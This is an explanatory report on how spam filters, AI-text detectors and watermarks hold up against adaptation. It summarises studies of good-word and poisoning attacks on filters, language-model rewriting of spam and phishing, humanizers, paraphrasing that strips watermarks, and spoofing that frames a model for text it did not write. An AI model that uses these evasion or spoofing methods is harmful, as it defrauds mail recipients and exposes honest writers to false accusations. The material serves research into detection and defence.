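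Bowers made a similar forecast in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* but expected the spammers to win. They could train their own filters on public mail and revise each message until it passed. A message with no suspicious words left would get past other filters too, so Bowers argued that filters' mistakes aren't independent. If they were, three filters that catch 90%, 99% and 50% of spam would together catch 99.95%. Reporting such a message would also train the filter to treat phrases like "I think you should consider" as signs of spam. Bowers predicted that word-counting filters would stop working within a year of wide deployment, and thought the only solutions were networks of trusted senders or a charge for sending email.

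The prediction failed. AOL had released such filters by August 2003, and two years later the best filter in the TREC tests still caught 98% of spam while blocking one legitimate message in a thousand. But Bowers was right that spammers could use a filter's own methods against it.

### Adding innocent words

In 2005 Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to a message to get it past a filter, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy (logistic regression), which adjusts all the word weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. Both filters add up the weights of a message's features and compare the total with a threshold.

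Because users had mislabelled some of the test mail, Lowd and Meek considered the raw error rates meaningless and published only comparisons. With both filters set to flag 10% of the mail labelled legitimate, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. To compare the filters' weaknesses, Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message was one unit over the threshold. Adding any set of words whose weights totalled −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through. The table shows how many words that took.

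| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Never works | Never works | None |
| Most common English words | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,000 to 4,300 |
| Best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 62,000 to 69,000 |

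Adding random words to spam to get it past filters backfired, because spammers had already padded so many messages this way that an obscure word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail. Adding the most common English words helped only slightly. A spammer could find better words without access to the filter by comparing word counts in public collections, such as news articles and archived spam.

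A spammer with an account behind the filter could do better by sending test messages to it. The spammer first finds a message just over the threshold by changing one word at a time, as in Lowd and Meek's other attack. Any dictionary word that gets this message through when added to it is a good word. Finding the best words takes many more test messages. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 to get 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

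The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, but spammers could fool it more easily by sending test messages. It gave some features very large weights, and a single feature could provide 63% of the change in score that a typical spam message needed to get through, compared with at most 13% for naive Bayes.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. When spammers added up to 100 of the best words to their messages, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and maximum entropy blocked 99.9% less. After retraining on a further 5,000 messages, with the spam disguised in this way, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, the simulated spammers kept using the same word lists, so the experiment didn't test filters against spammers who look for new words after each update. Lowd and Meek assumed that retraining would be faster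 than the search for new words.

### Spam that damages the filter

Spammers can try to poison a filter when it is retrained, because they write part of the training data. By 2006, filter vendors disagreed about whether this worked. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that their opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, described word-counting filters as vulnerable. Process Software and Graham, who had built word-counting filters, said that poisoning had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, since he worked on POPFile, another word-counting filter.

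Part of the confusion was that people used "poisoning" both for innocent words that get a message past the filter and for messages that corrupt the filter itself. There was some evidence that spam could corrupt a filter. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test mail. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

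Graham-Cumming tried a different attack, sending spam that contained a single "word" of eight random letters. Each new word slightly lowered the filter's estimate of how common every real spam word was. The filter's detection rate fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, but it took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered. Deleting rare words from the filter's records would have defeated the attack. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat.

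Two years later Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found an attack that took much less effort, against SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attacker tries to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that its users turn it off. To do this, the attacker sends messages that each contain an English dictionary of 98,568 words. When users correctly report these messages as spam, the filter raises the spam score of every word in them, including words that appear in legitimate mail. About 100 such messages among 10,000 training messages, or 1%, were enough to make the filter useless to most people.

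The 1% figure is a little misleading because the messages were so long. At 2% of the training mail, they contained about seven times as many words as all the other messages together, so at 1% they would still have supplied more than three quarters of the words. The worst-case error floor for 1% malicious noise is about 1%, so the collapse came from the way SpamBayes counts words rather than from a limit on what any filter could learn.

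Nelson and colleagues also found a defence. Before training on a message, the filter adds it to a small sample and checks how many more legitimate messages it would then misclassify. In a small test, this identified every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

The defence failed against a more selective attack. For example, a company that wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid could send the customer spam full of the competitor's name, products and staff, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. In the experiment, an attacker who sent 300 such messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's decision on 60% of targets. The defence doesn't detect this attack because the damage affects a message that hasn't arrived yet.

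### Tricks that came and went

Microsoft trained its first spam filter on mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. Words like "free" and "money" remained good indicators of spam for a long time, but spammers learned to avoid them as more people used filters. By 2007 its Hotmail service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message so that it could update its filters quickly.

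Spammers dropped tricks that stopped working. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced ordinary letters with numerical web codes, which look normal on the screen. Legitimate mail hardly ever does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 it had disappeared. Over the same period, another trick, splitting suspicious words with invisible web comments, rose from 7% to 15% of spam. It has many variants that are harder to detect.

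Spammers also put the sales pitch in an image and surrounded it with harmless words. They first stored the images on websites, so email providers blocked images loaded from the web. Spammers then attached the images to the messages, and providers began to recognise identical copies. In response, spammers varied each copy at random or cut it into pieces that came together only on the recipient's screen.

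Filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks older, and spammers adapted to some of Hotmail's new techniques within a week. But when the TREC organisers ran old and new filters on old and new mail, they found no material difference related to the mail's age. Both results make sense if spammers kept changing disguises without making their spam more like legitimate mail, so that the spam bell curve moved but didn't overlap more with the legitimate-mail curve. The TREC result is limited evidence for this, because spammers couldn't adapt the stored spam to the filters being tested.

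### Judging the sender

Spammers can easily change their wording, so providers looked for evidence that is harder to fake. They began with the sending computer's internet address. But lists of blocked addresses were often updated only once an hour, and in that time a spammer could send tens of millions of messages and move to another address. Spammers could also rent other people's hijacked computers, in one case for $3 a month each.

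Two newer systems, SPF and DKIM, let a provider check which domain sent a message. SPF lists the computers that may send mail for the domain, and DKIM adds a cryptographic signature. Neither shows whether the domain's owner is honest. When Sender ID, a similar system, came out in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. But once a provider can confirm who sent each message, it can keep a record of each sender's behaviour.

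*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail used sender reputation to filter spam. According to a summary of the paper in *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a domain's reputation was the percentage of its mail that wasn't spam, based on users' reports and the system's own past decisions. Mail from domains below about 5% went to the spam folder, and mail from domains above about 80% went to the inbox. Only mail from domains in between needed a statistical filter, and most domains were near one end or the other. Gmail could confirm the sender of 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam.

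A good reputation is hard to build because recipients have to want the sender's mail, but spammers can exploit someone else's. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 account of Google's methods by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes spammers who opened thousands of accounts at reputable free email services by paying people or tricking them into solving the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. Gmail also relied heavily on the rule that friends don't send each other spam. Hearn (2014), in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, recalls that this rule stopped working when criminals hijacked large numbers of accounts and used them to spam the owners' friends.

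Reputation also depends on users' reports, which are incomplete. A determined campaign can change its source and content every hour, and many people never report anything. A provider that treats unreported messages as wanted creates the one-sided label noise described earlier. Taylor and colleagues say that Google uses rules of thumb to choose training messages, along with methods that learn from both labelled and unlabelled mail.

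Because Google wanted to keep spammers from learning about the filter, it had a harder time collecting corrections. Sorting the spam folder by score would help users find legitimate mail that the filter had blocked, but it would also show spammers how close their test messages had come to passing.

Complaints now affect legitimate businesses too. According to Leave Me Alone, a company that helps people clean up their inboxes, Google advises bulk senders to keep complaints below 0.1% of their mail and to avoid reaching 0.3%.

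### What does 99.9% mean?

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. That corresponds to a false negative rate below 0.1%. The figure doesn't include legitimate mail that Gmail blocks by mistake, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

An earlier figure comes from Van Allen (2015), *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, which reported Google's statement that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam. The headline describes this as blocking 99.9% of spam, but that is a different measure. Suppose a user is sent 1,000 wanted messages and 4,000 spam messages. Blocking 99.9% of the spam lets four spam messages through, which make up about 0.4% of the inbox. To keep spam below 0.1% of the inbox, the filter can let only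 one through, so it has to block 99.975% of the spam.

Kumaran (2019), in *Spam does not bring us joy*, said Gmail already blocked more than 99.9% of bad mail and that new software was catching an additional 100 million spam messages a day. If all of those came from the 0.1% that used to get through, people must have been sending Gmail users more than 100 billion bad messages a day. Google's current figure of nearly 10 million a minute is about 14 billion a day, so either the volume has fallen a great deal or the figures count different things.

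A provider also needs a way to learn about the spam it misses. Google defines spam as anything the user doesn't want, but if a user deletes an unwanted message without reporting it, Google may have no record of the mistake. And because the percentage counts messages, blocking millions of copies of a crude advertisement can keep it high even when a few frauds succeed.

In 2023 Google announced that a new text encoder, RETVec, had raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and lowered its false positive rate by 19.4%. RETVec turns text into numbers for a classifier, and copes better with misspellings, invisible characters and letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets. A detection rate of 99.9% can't rise by 38%, so the figure must apply to only part of the system. If it means that the text classifier now catches 1.38 times as much spam, the old version caught at most about 72% of the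 spam it was tested on. Gmail's other layers of protection would then be catching much of the spam.

Gmail added a language model in 2024. 9to5Google's *Gmail's latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that the model helped block 20% more spam and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports each day. In the first month of that year's holiday season, 35% fewer scams reached inboxes than a year earlier.

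### Spam written by language models

Spammers now have the AI that Graham said they would need. Estimates from a large collection of malicious emails suggest that by April 2025, language models wrote at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of messages in which a criminal impersonates a business contact. Columbia Engineering reports that attackers mainly use the models to correct spelling and grammar and have not changed their strategies much.

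Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested the rewriting Graham had in mind. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to make old spam less aggressive and replace suspicious wording while keeping the links. They then sent the rewritten emails to SpamAssassin, first with the original headers and then with most of them removed.

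| | Original headers | Most headers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Spam missed before rewriting | 38.3% | 91.0% |
| Previously caught spam missed after rewriting | 9.4% | 73.7% |

Rewriting spam with a language model worked well only when the filter had little besides the text to judge. Replacing suspicious words one at a time got at most 0.4% of messages through. Each rewrite cost 0.17 cents, and a spammer can send it to thousands of people. GPT-3.5 refused 20 to 25% of the requests to rewrite spam, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%.

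The results may not apply to current mail. The spam was almost 20 years old and came from SpamAssassin's own public collection, and the filter used its default settings. The 73.7% figure is also based on only 137 messages, because SpamAssassin caught so few without the headers.

Some commercial filters have done badly on phishing emails written by AI. Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* describes a 2025 study in which Opara, Modesti and Golightly sent 63 phishing emails written by a version of GPT-4 to three providers. Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. Yahoo blocked 90%, but it also blocked 58 to 66% of legitimate emails written by AI, so it wasn't good at telling phishing from legitimate emails.

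These figures are compatible with Google's 99.9%. The test used 63 messages, far fewer than a spam campaign, so the providers didn't have many user reports to learn from. It resembles the first hours of a small, targeted attack, which barely affects a percentage based on billions of messages.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested ten phishing detectors without retraining them. Nine did worse on phishing written by language models than on phishing written by people. The best detector's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two sets of messages also differed in other ways, so authorship may not explain the whole drop.

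A more controlled comparison gave different language models the same instructions and tested ten detectors on the phishing they produced. One detector caught only 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing, while another caught 87.8%. Each detector's performance also varied with the model that generated the phishing. All ten relied mainly on the text and lacked the other evidence available to an email provider.

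Language models can also filter mail, but the older ones tested so far often flagged too much legitimate mail. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 97.25% accurate on 381 emails and had no false positives. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), the newer Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate English mail and 30.6% of legitimate mail in Bangla. Even at 2.4%, someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose more than one of them.

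### Why did filters keep working?

Filters need retraining because a disguise keeps working until the filter learns it. Lowd and Meek's experiment shows how much retraining can recover, and Hotmail's filters went out of date within weeks without it. But retraining helps only while disguised messages still differ from wanted mail. If a language model can make the text of a fraudulent invoice match that of a real one, a filter that sees only the text has reached an accuracy ceiling that retraining can't raise.

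Evidence about the sender raises that ceiling by giving the filter another input. The clearest evidence for this is Josten and Weis's experiment, in which the same kind of rewriting worked about eight times as often when most of the headers were missing. Real spammers would also try to change their headers, so the experiment probably overstates the protection. But changing them convincingly requires a trusted domain or somebody else's account, which a language model can't generate.

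Economic pressure on spammers curbed spam less than Graham had hoped. Spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, even as filters spread. Filters may have made each message less profitable, but sending more messages cost almost nothing. Costs limited spammers more when they needed something scarce, such as a sender with a good reputation.

Language models have further weakened the economic defence. Graham expected bland messages to attract fewer responses, but a model can write messages that look innocent and still persuade. In an experiment with 7,700 people, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that personalized emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, at minimal extra cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* estimates that automation can make large phishing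 campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. At that rate, criminals could spend much more on hijacked accounts and trusted domains.

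## Can text written by AI be told from human writing reliably?

The best commercial detectors rarely label human writing as AI text, and they detect almost everything a language model writes from a plain prompt. But they miss at least a tenth of the text in which a model imitates a particular author. In one 2026 test, they missed at least 96% of AI text that a disguising tool had rewritten. When a person and a model have both worked on a text, people may not agree on the correct label.

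### A limit for every detector

The total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text, on its scale from 0 to 1, limits the AUC of any detector. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2.

A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, so the ROC curve can't rise above a line that starts at a height of TV, climbs at 45 degrees and reaches the top of the graph where the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The graph is a square with sides of length 1, and the line cuts a triangle off its top left corner. The triangle's two short sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)² ÷ 2. That leaves an area of 1 − (1 − TV)² ÷ 2 under the line, which multiplies out to the formula.

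| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest accuracy with equally common classes | Most AI text caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 55% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 95% | 91% |

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is 0.5, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.875, and a university that accepts false flags on only 1% of honest essays would catch at most about half of the AI-written ones. Catching 90% of them at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

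For any distribution of human text, there is some distribution of AI text for which the best detector reaches the limit. For other pairs, the best detector falls short of it. The two bell curves in the earlier spam task have a TV of 0.683, so the formula gives a limit of 0.950 on the AUC, but the best possible AUC is 0.921.

The formula doesn't determine how large TV is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder because better models will write more like people. They tested this assumption on artificial texts of three words and on four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In both cases, the larger models' output was closer to the original text. But to make the GPT-2 calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order of the groups. Merging words can hide differences but can't create them,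 so the true distance could be much larger.

A more capable model may also write less like a person. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then train it further to give helpful answers. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues in which commercial detectors classified text from base models, which lack this further training, as human. This suggests that the further training produces much of the style that detectors recognise.

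### Does more text help?

A detector can sometimes judge many texts from one source, such as a social media account with hundreds of posts. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) used this example to answer the pessimistic argument. They showed that if AI and human texts differ at all, the total variation distance between a collection of independent AI texts and one of independent human texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

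Suppose that 55% of a model's sentences contain a comma, compared with 45% of people's sentences, and that nothing else differs. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is 0.1, so the best possible detector errs 45% of the time. If the sentences are independent, counting the sentences with commas reduces the error to about 16% for a sample of 100 sentences, 2% for 400, and less than 0.1% for 1,000. The number of sentences needed for a given accuracy grows as 1 ÷ TV², so halving the difference would quadruple the number needed. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general result of this form.

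Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when the distributions of human and AI text move closer together, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe what more evidence can achieve while the distributions still differ.

The reply doesn't establish how much independent evidence a real case provides. Sentences in the same essay share a topic, an author and a plan, so each adds less new information than a separate text would. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples, for which more text is needed. Schnell notes that a longer text can't make the best possible detector worse, but the detector's error doesn't necessarily approach zero as the text gets longer.

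Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* that the amount of text available depends on the application. A platform can examine an account's whole history, while a lecturer may have only one essay. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) adds that the reply assumes the distributions of human and AI text are both known. A lecturer doesn't know the distribution of one student's writing, and a class contains many kinds of writer.

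### Early detectors and predictable prose

OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Many other early detectors relied on perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models usually choose likely words.

People can write predictably too. Schnell describes a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, because the richer vocabulary was harder to predict.

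Well-known texts can also have low perplexity, because they may be in a language model's training data. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (October 2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch suggests this as a reason a detector labeled a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book as AI-written with 98.7% confidence.

A detector built for one kind of writing can avoid such errors. Jiang and colleagues developed detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American university admissions test. They reported almost perfect results and no sign of bias against non-native speakers. Schnell sees no contradiction with Liang's study, because the detectors and the essays were different. A detector's error rate applies to a particular collection of texts and may change with the writers, the subject or the AI model.

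### What current detectors miss

Newer detectors rely less on perplexity. According to Epoch AI, Pangram is a neural network that doesn't use perplexity, and its developers repeatedly train it on human texts that are hard for it to classify. Originality.ai is also a classifier trained on labelled human and AI text. GPTZero still uses perplexity and also measures how much it varies within a text.

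Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested all three detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and the same number of matching passages from each of four language models. The passages ranged from product reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of about 1,000. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model.

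With the best threshold for each kind of text, Pangram missed at most 2% of AI passages in any category and flagged at most 0.8% of human ones. These figures slightly understate its error rates, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test. GPTZero scored about 0.7% of human passages so high that any threshold that cleared them would also clear all the AI text. An open detector designed for GPT-2 flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, so a free older tool is a poor guide to what current detectors can do.

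In July 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each, by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 297 passages from short, plain prompts and another 297 imitating the authors' styles. The table shows the share of each group that the detectors got wrong.

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
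|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI, plain prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitation, fiction only | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitation, blogs only | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitation, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

All three detectors did worst on scientific writing. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, although so small a sample gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. Scientific papers follow strict conventions, which may leave less room for a recognisable human or AI style.

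These tests also put a lower bound on the accuracy ceiling. TV is at least the share of AI text caught minus the false positive rate. Pangram caught 90% of the imitations and flagged no human text, so TV was at least about 0.9 for these passages, ignoring sampling error. For the scientific passages, it was at least about 0.75. The missed passages don't prove that AI and human writing overlap, since a better detector might have caught them.

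A detector that wrongly flags none of 495 human passages could still have a false positive rate as high as about 0.6%, if the passages were independent. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 60 of them. Each author supplied five passages, so the passages were not fully independent and the uncertainty is greater.

False positives matter less when the aim is to estimate a proportion. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, used Pangram to estimate that AI had written about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines. A false positive rate of 0.6% would hardly change that figure, but a person wrongly accused of using AI could lose a degree or a job.

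False positives also change how honest people write. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client's detectors had flagged a sample she had written herself. The client hired someone else, though she said the result was not the deciding factor. McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, only to keep detectors from flagging her work.

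### Why do tests of humanizers disagree?

Humanizers are programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. In an early study, Sadasivan and colleagues had a language model paraphrase AI text several times. The share that one of OpenAI's detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 100% to 60%. The AUC of a perplexity-based detector fell from 0.965 to 0.252, which means it usually ranked the paraphrased text as more human than real human text.

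Results for current detectors conflict. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Pangram missed at most 5% in any category, while Originality.ai missed 2% to 21% and GPTZero 26% to 77%. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested a newer version of Pangram in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), using research abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten or written from scratch. Pangram missed 14% to 19% of these. After another humanizer, Undetectable AI, had rewritten them, Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96%.

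Text length doesn't explain the difference. The humanized abstracts averaged about 230 words, whereas the product reviews that Pangram still detected had fewer than 80 before StealthGPT rewrote them.

The kind of text may explain part of it, since detectors also did worst on scientific writing in Epoch AI's test. But it can't explain everything, because a third of the AI abstracts were new ones the model wrote from the article alone, and Pangram missed fewer than 3% of those before the humanizer rewrote them and, judging by the overall figures, at least about 90% afterwards.

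The studies also used different thresholds. Karr and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, while Jabarian and Imas chose thresholds as low as 0.002 for some short texts. If Jabarian and Imas kept those thresholds for the humanized text, Pangram would have caught humanized reviews that it would have missed at 0.5. For novels, though, their threshold was at the top of the scale, and Pangram still missed none.

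Wang and colleagues found that StealthGPT evaded detection better than Undetectable AI in the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, where seven commercial detectors scored text from 11 humanizers. On average, the detectors gave text from StealthGPT a 60% probability of being human, compared with 13% for text from Undetectable AI, the lowest of the 11. The highest was 96%, for WriteHuman. The leaderboard's texts were essays, blog posts, emails, marketing copy and news, with no research abstracts.

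The most likely explanation is that each result applies to one version of a humanizer, at particular settings, against one version of a detector. Wang and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which a team that included Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, examined 19 humanizers and then trained a detector to resist them. Pangram may therefore have been trained to recognise text from StealthGPT before Jabarian and Imas tested it, and Undetectable AI may have changed since. Spammers and spam filters adapted to each other in the same way. Separating the effects of tool, genre and date would require running several humanizers on the same texts in the same month.

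Disguising AI text also damages it. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived the rewriting. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes only reworded sample phrases in quotation marks, but counting only numbers and names, the range was still 11% to 58%. WriteHuman, the tool whose text looked most human to the detectors, had the highest rate, but across all 11 tools there was no reliable link between evading detectors and changing facts. A student who submits humanized text without checking it may lose marks for errors even if detectors don't flag it.

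Humanized text that defeats one detector may still be distinguishable from human writing. Wang and colleagues also compared 92 passages from US government agencies with AI rewrites and with versions that an open humanizer had produced from those rewrites. On the humanized versions, the perplexity-based detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUCs of only 0.65 and 0.69, while Jev, a general-purpose model asked who had produced each text, reached 0.864. By the formula of Sadasivan and colleagues, an AUC of 0.864 is possible only if TV is at least 0.48, so the older detectors were performing below the ceiling. Jev still wasn't accurate enough to support accusations, since at its ordinary threshold it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI.

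### Who wrote a text that a model edited?

Some students ask a model to correct their grammar, some write every sentence themselves from a model's outline, and others supply the argument and rework a model's draft. Schnell points out that "AI-written" could refer to the ideas, the structure, the first draft or most of the words, and these definitions give different answers for the same essay. A detector's error rate has no clear meaning until someone chooses a definition.

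A detector's error rate depends on what counts as "AI-written", which better software can't settle. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose of human abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which was more than a grammar check but added no new research. Pangram flagged 64% of the results. It therefore missed 36% of AI texts if "AI-written" means that a model chose much of the wording, but wrongly flagged 64% of human texts if it means that a model did the work.

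In this experiment, honest authors who had a model polish their own abstracts were far more likely to be flagged than people who had a model write one and then ran it through a humanizer. Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector's score should not be the only evidence of misconduct.

Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 15% of those from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. The most likely reason for the increase is that some of the recent authors used AI, but nobody knows which ones, so these flags can't be counted as right or wrong. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent abstracts in theology and only 2% in chemistry. *Trusting AI to Detect AI* reports the opposite bias, against science and engineering, and attributes it to the formulaic style of technical writing. Detectors' errors may therefore depend on the subject in ways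 that vary by detector.

Some detectors have a third label, "Mixed", for text that is partly human and partly AI. Counting "Mixed" as a detection catches more AI use but also produces more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of university applications, found that both GPTZero and Pangram had low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when "Mixed" counted too, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when its low-confidence verdicts were also included. Epoch AI found that counting "Mixed" as a detection would have reduced Pangram's misses from 10% to 6% on text that imitated an author.

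Tests on mixed text give very different results. In a June 2026 study of four detectors on 160 academic papers, described by NPR, Pangram was the most consistent. It detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI text, and in 37 of 40 where a person had rewritten AI text. *Trusting AI to Detect AI* found that up to 88% of AI text could escape detection when combined with human editing.

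Recognising that a text contains some AI writing is also easier than measuring how much. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports on a study of 81 essays that Lucky Atamhenwan submitted to Turnitin, a service that checks student work. The results suggest that such tools may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use. Universities that allow only light use need to tell the two apart.

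### Marking AI text at the source

Developers can make AI text easier to detect by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule uses the previous word to sort the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model favours green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the green words. Watermarking increases the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text instead of relying on existing differences.

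Suppose half of all words are green at each step, so about 50% of the words in human text are green, and the watermark raises this to 70% in watermarked text. A detector that flags any 200-word passage with more than 128 green words would catch about 96% of watermarked passages and wrongly flag about 3 human passages in 100,000. For 50-word passages, a detector with a similar false positive rate could catch only about 10% of watermarked ones.

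Paraphrasing weakens a watermark because it replaces many of the words that form the pattern. In experiments on passages of about 300 tokens, Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing reduced the detection rate for watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Human judges still rated about 70% of the paraphrases highly for preserving the content.

Ghosal and colleagues explain that the limit set by TV also applies here, with TV measured between paraphrased text and human text. If the paraphraser writes exactly like a person, no watermark can survive. If it only weakens the watermark, more text can make up for the loss, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues later found. In the example, suppose paraphrasing lowers the share of green words from 70% to 55%. The excess over human text is then a quarter of what it was, so the detector needs about 16 times as many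 words, or 3,200 instead of 200.

Watermarks can also lead to false accusations. Sadasivan and colleagues studied a watermarked model's output, worked out part of the watermark's secret rule, and composed text that the detector mistook for the model's. The detector's AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.013. An attacker could use this method to make a company's model appear to have produced offensive text. Watermarks also don't help if the writer uses a model without one, so all the major developers would have to adopt them.

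Developers could instead store everything their models write and search it for a match to the text in question. In another experiment by Sadasivan and colleagues, this method caught almost all AI text after one round of paraphrasing, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five. The method also requires keeping users' conversations, which is a serious risk to their privacy.

Other evidence can come from outside the finished text. Schnell recommends keeping drafts, notes and signed records of how a document was produced, although people can manipulate some of these. A lecturer can also ask a student to explain an example or defend the argument under a new assumption, choosing each question based on the last answer. Unlike a detector, which has only the essay to work with, the lecturer can look for questions that a student who didn't do the work would struggle to answer. A student may do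 badly because of nerves, but the conversation tests whether the student understands the essay, which may be what the lecturer most wants to know.

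## Do detectors of malware, deepfakes and harmful chatbot requests follow the same pattern?

Detectors of malware, deepfakes and harmful chatbot requests broadly follow the same pattern as spam filters. They do well on cases like those in their training data, and worse on newer cases or ones that have already evaded other detectors. Retraining recovers some of the loss. Chatbot developers have an advantage because they can inspect the request, the answer and the model's internal workings, whereas a deepfake detector may have only a short clip to analyze.

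### Testing on old malware

Malware is harmful software, such as a program that steals passwords or locks a user's files until the user pays. In the 2010s, researchers reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for classifiers of Android malware. F1 combines precision, P, with the share of targets caught, R:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R).

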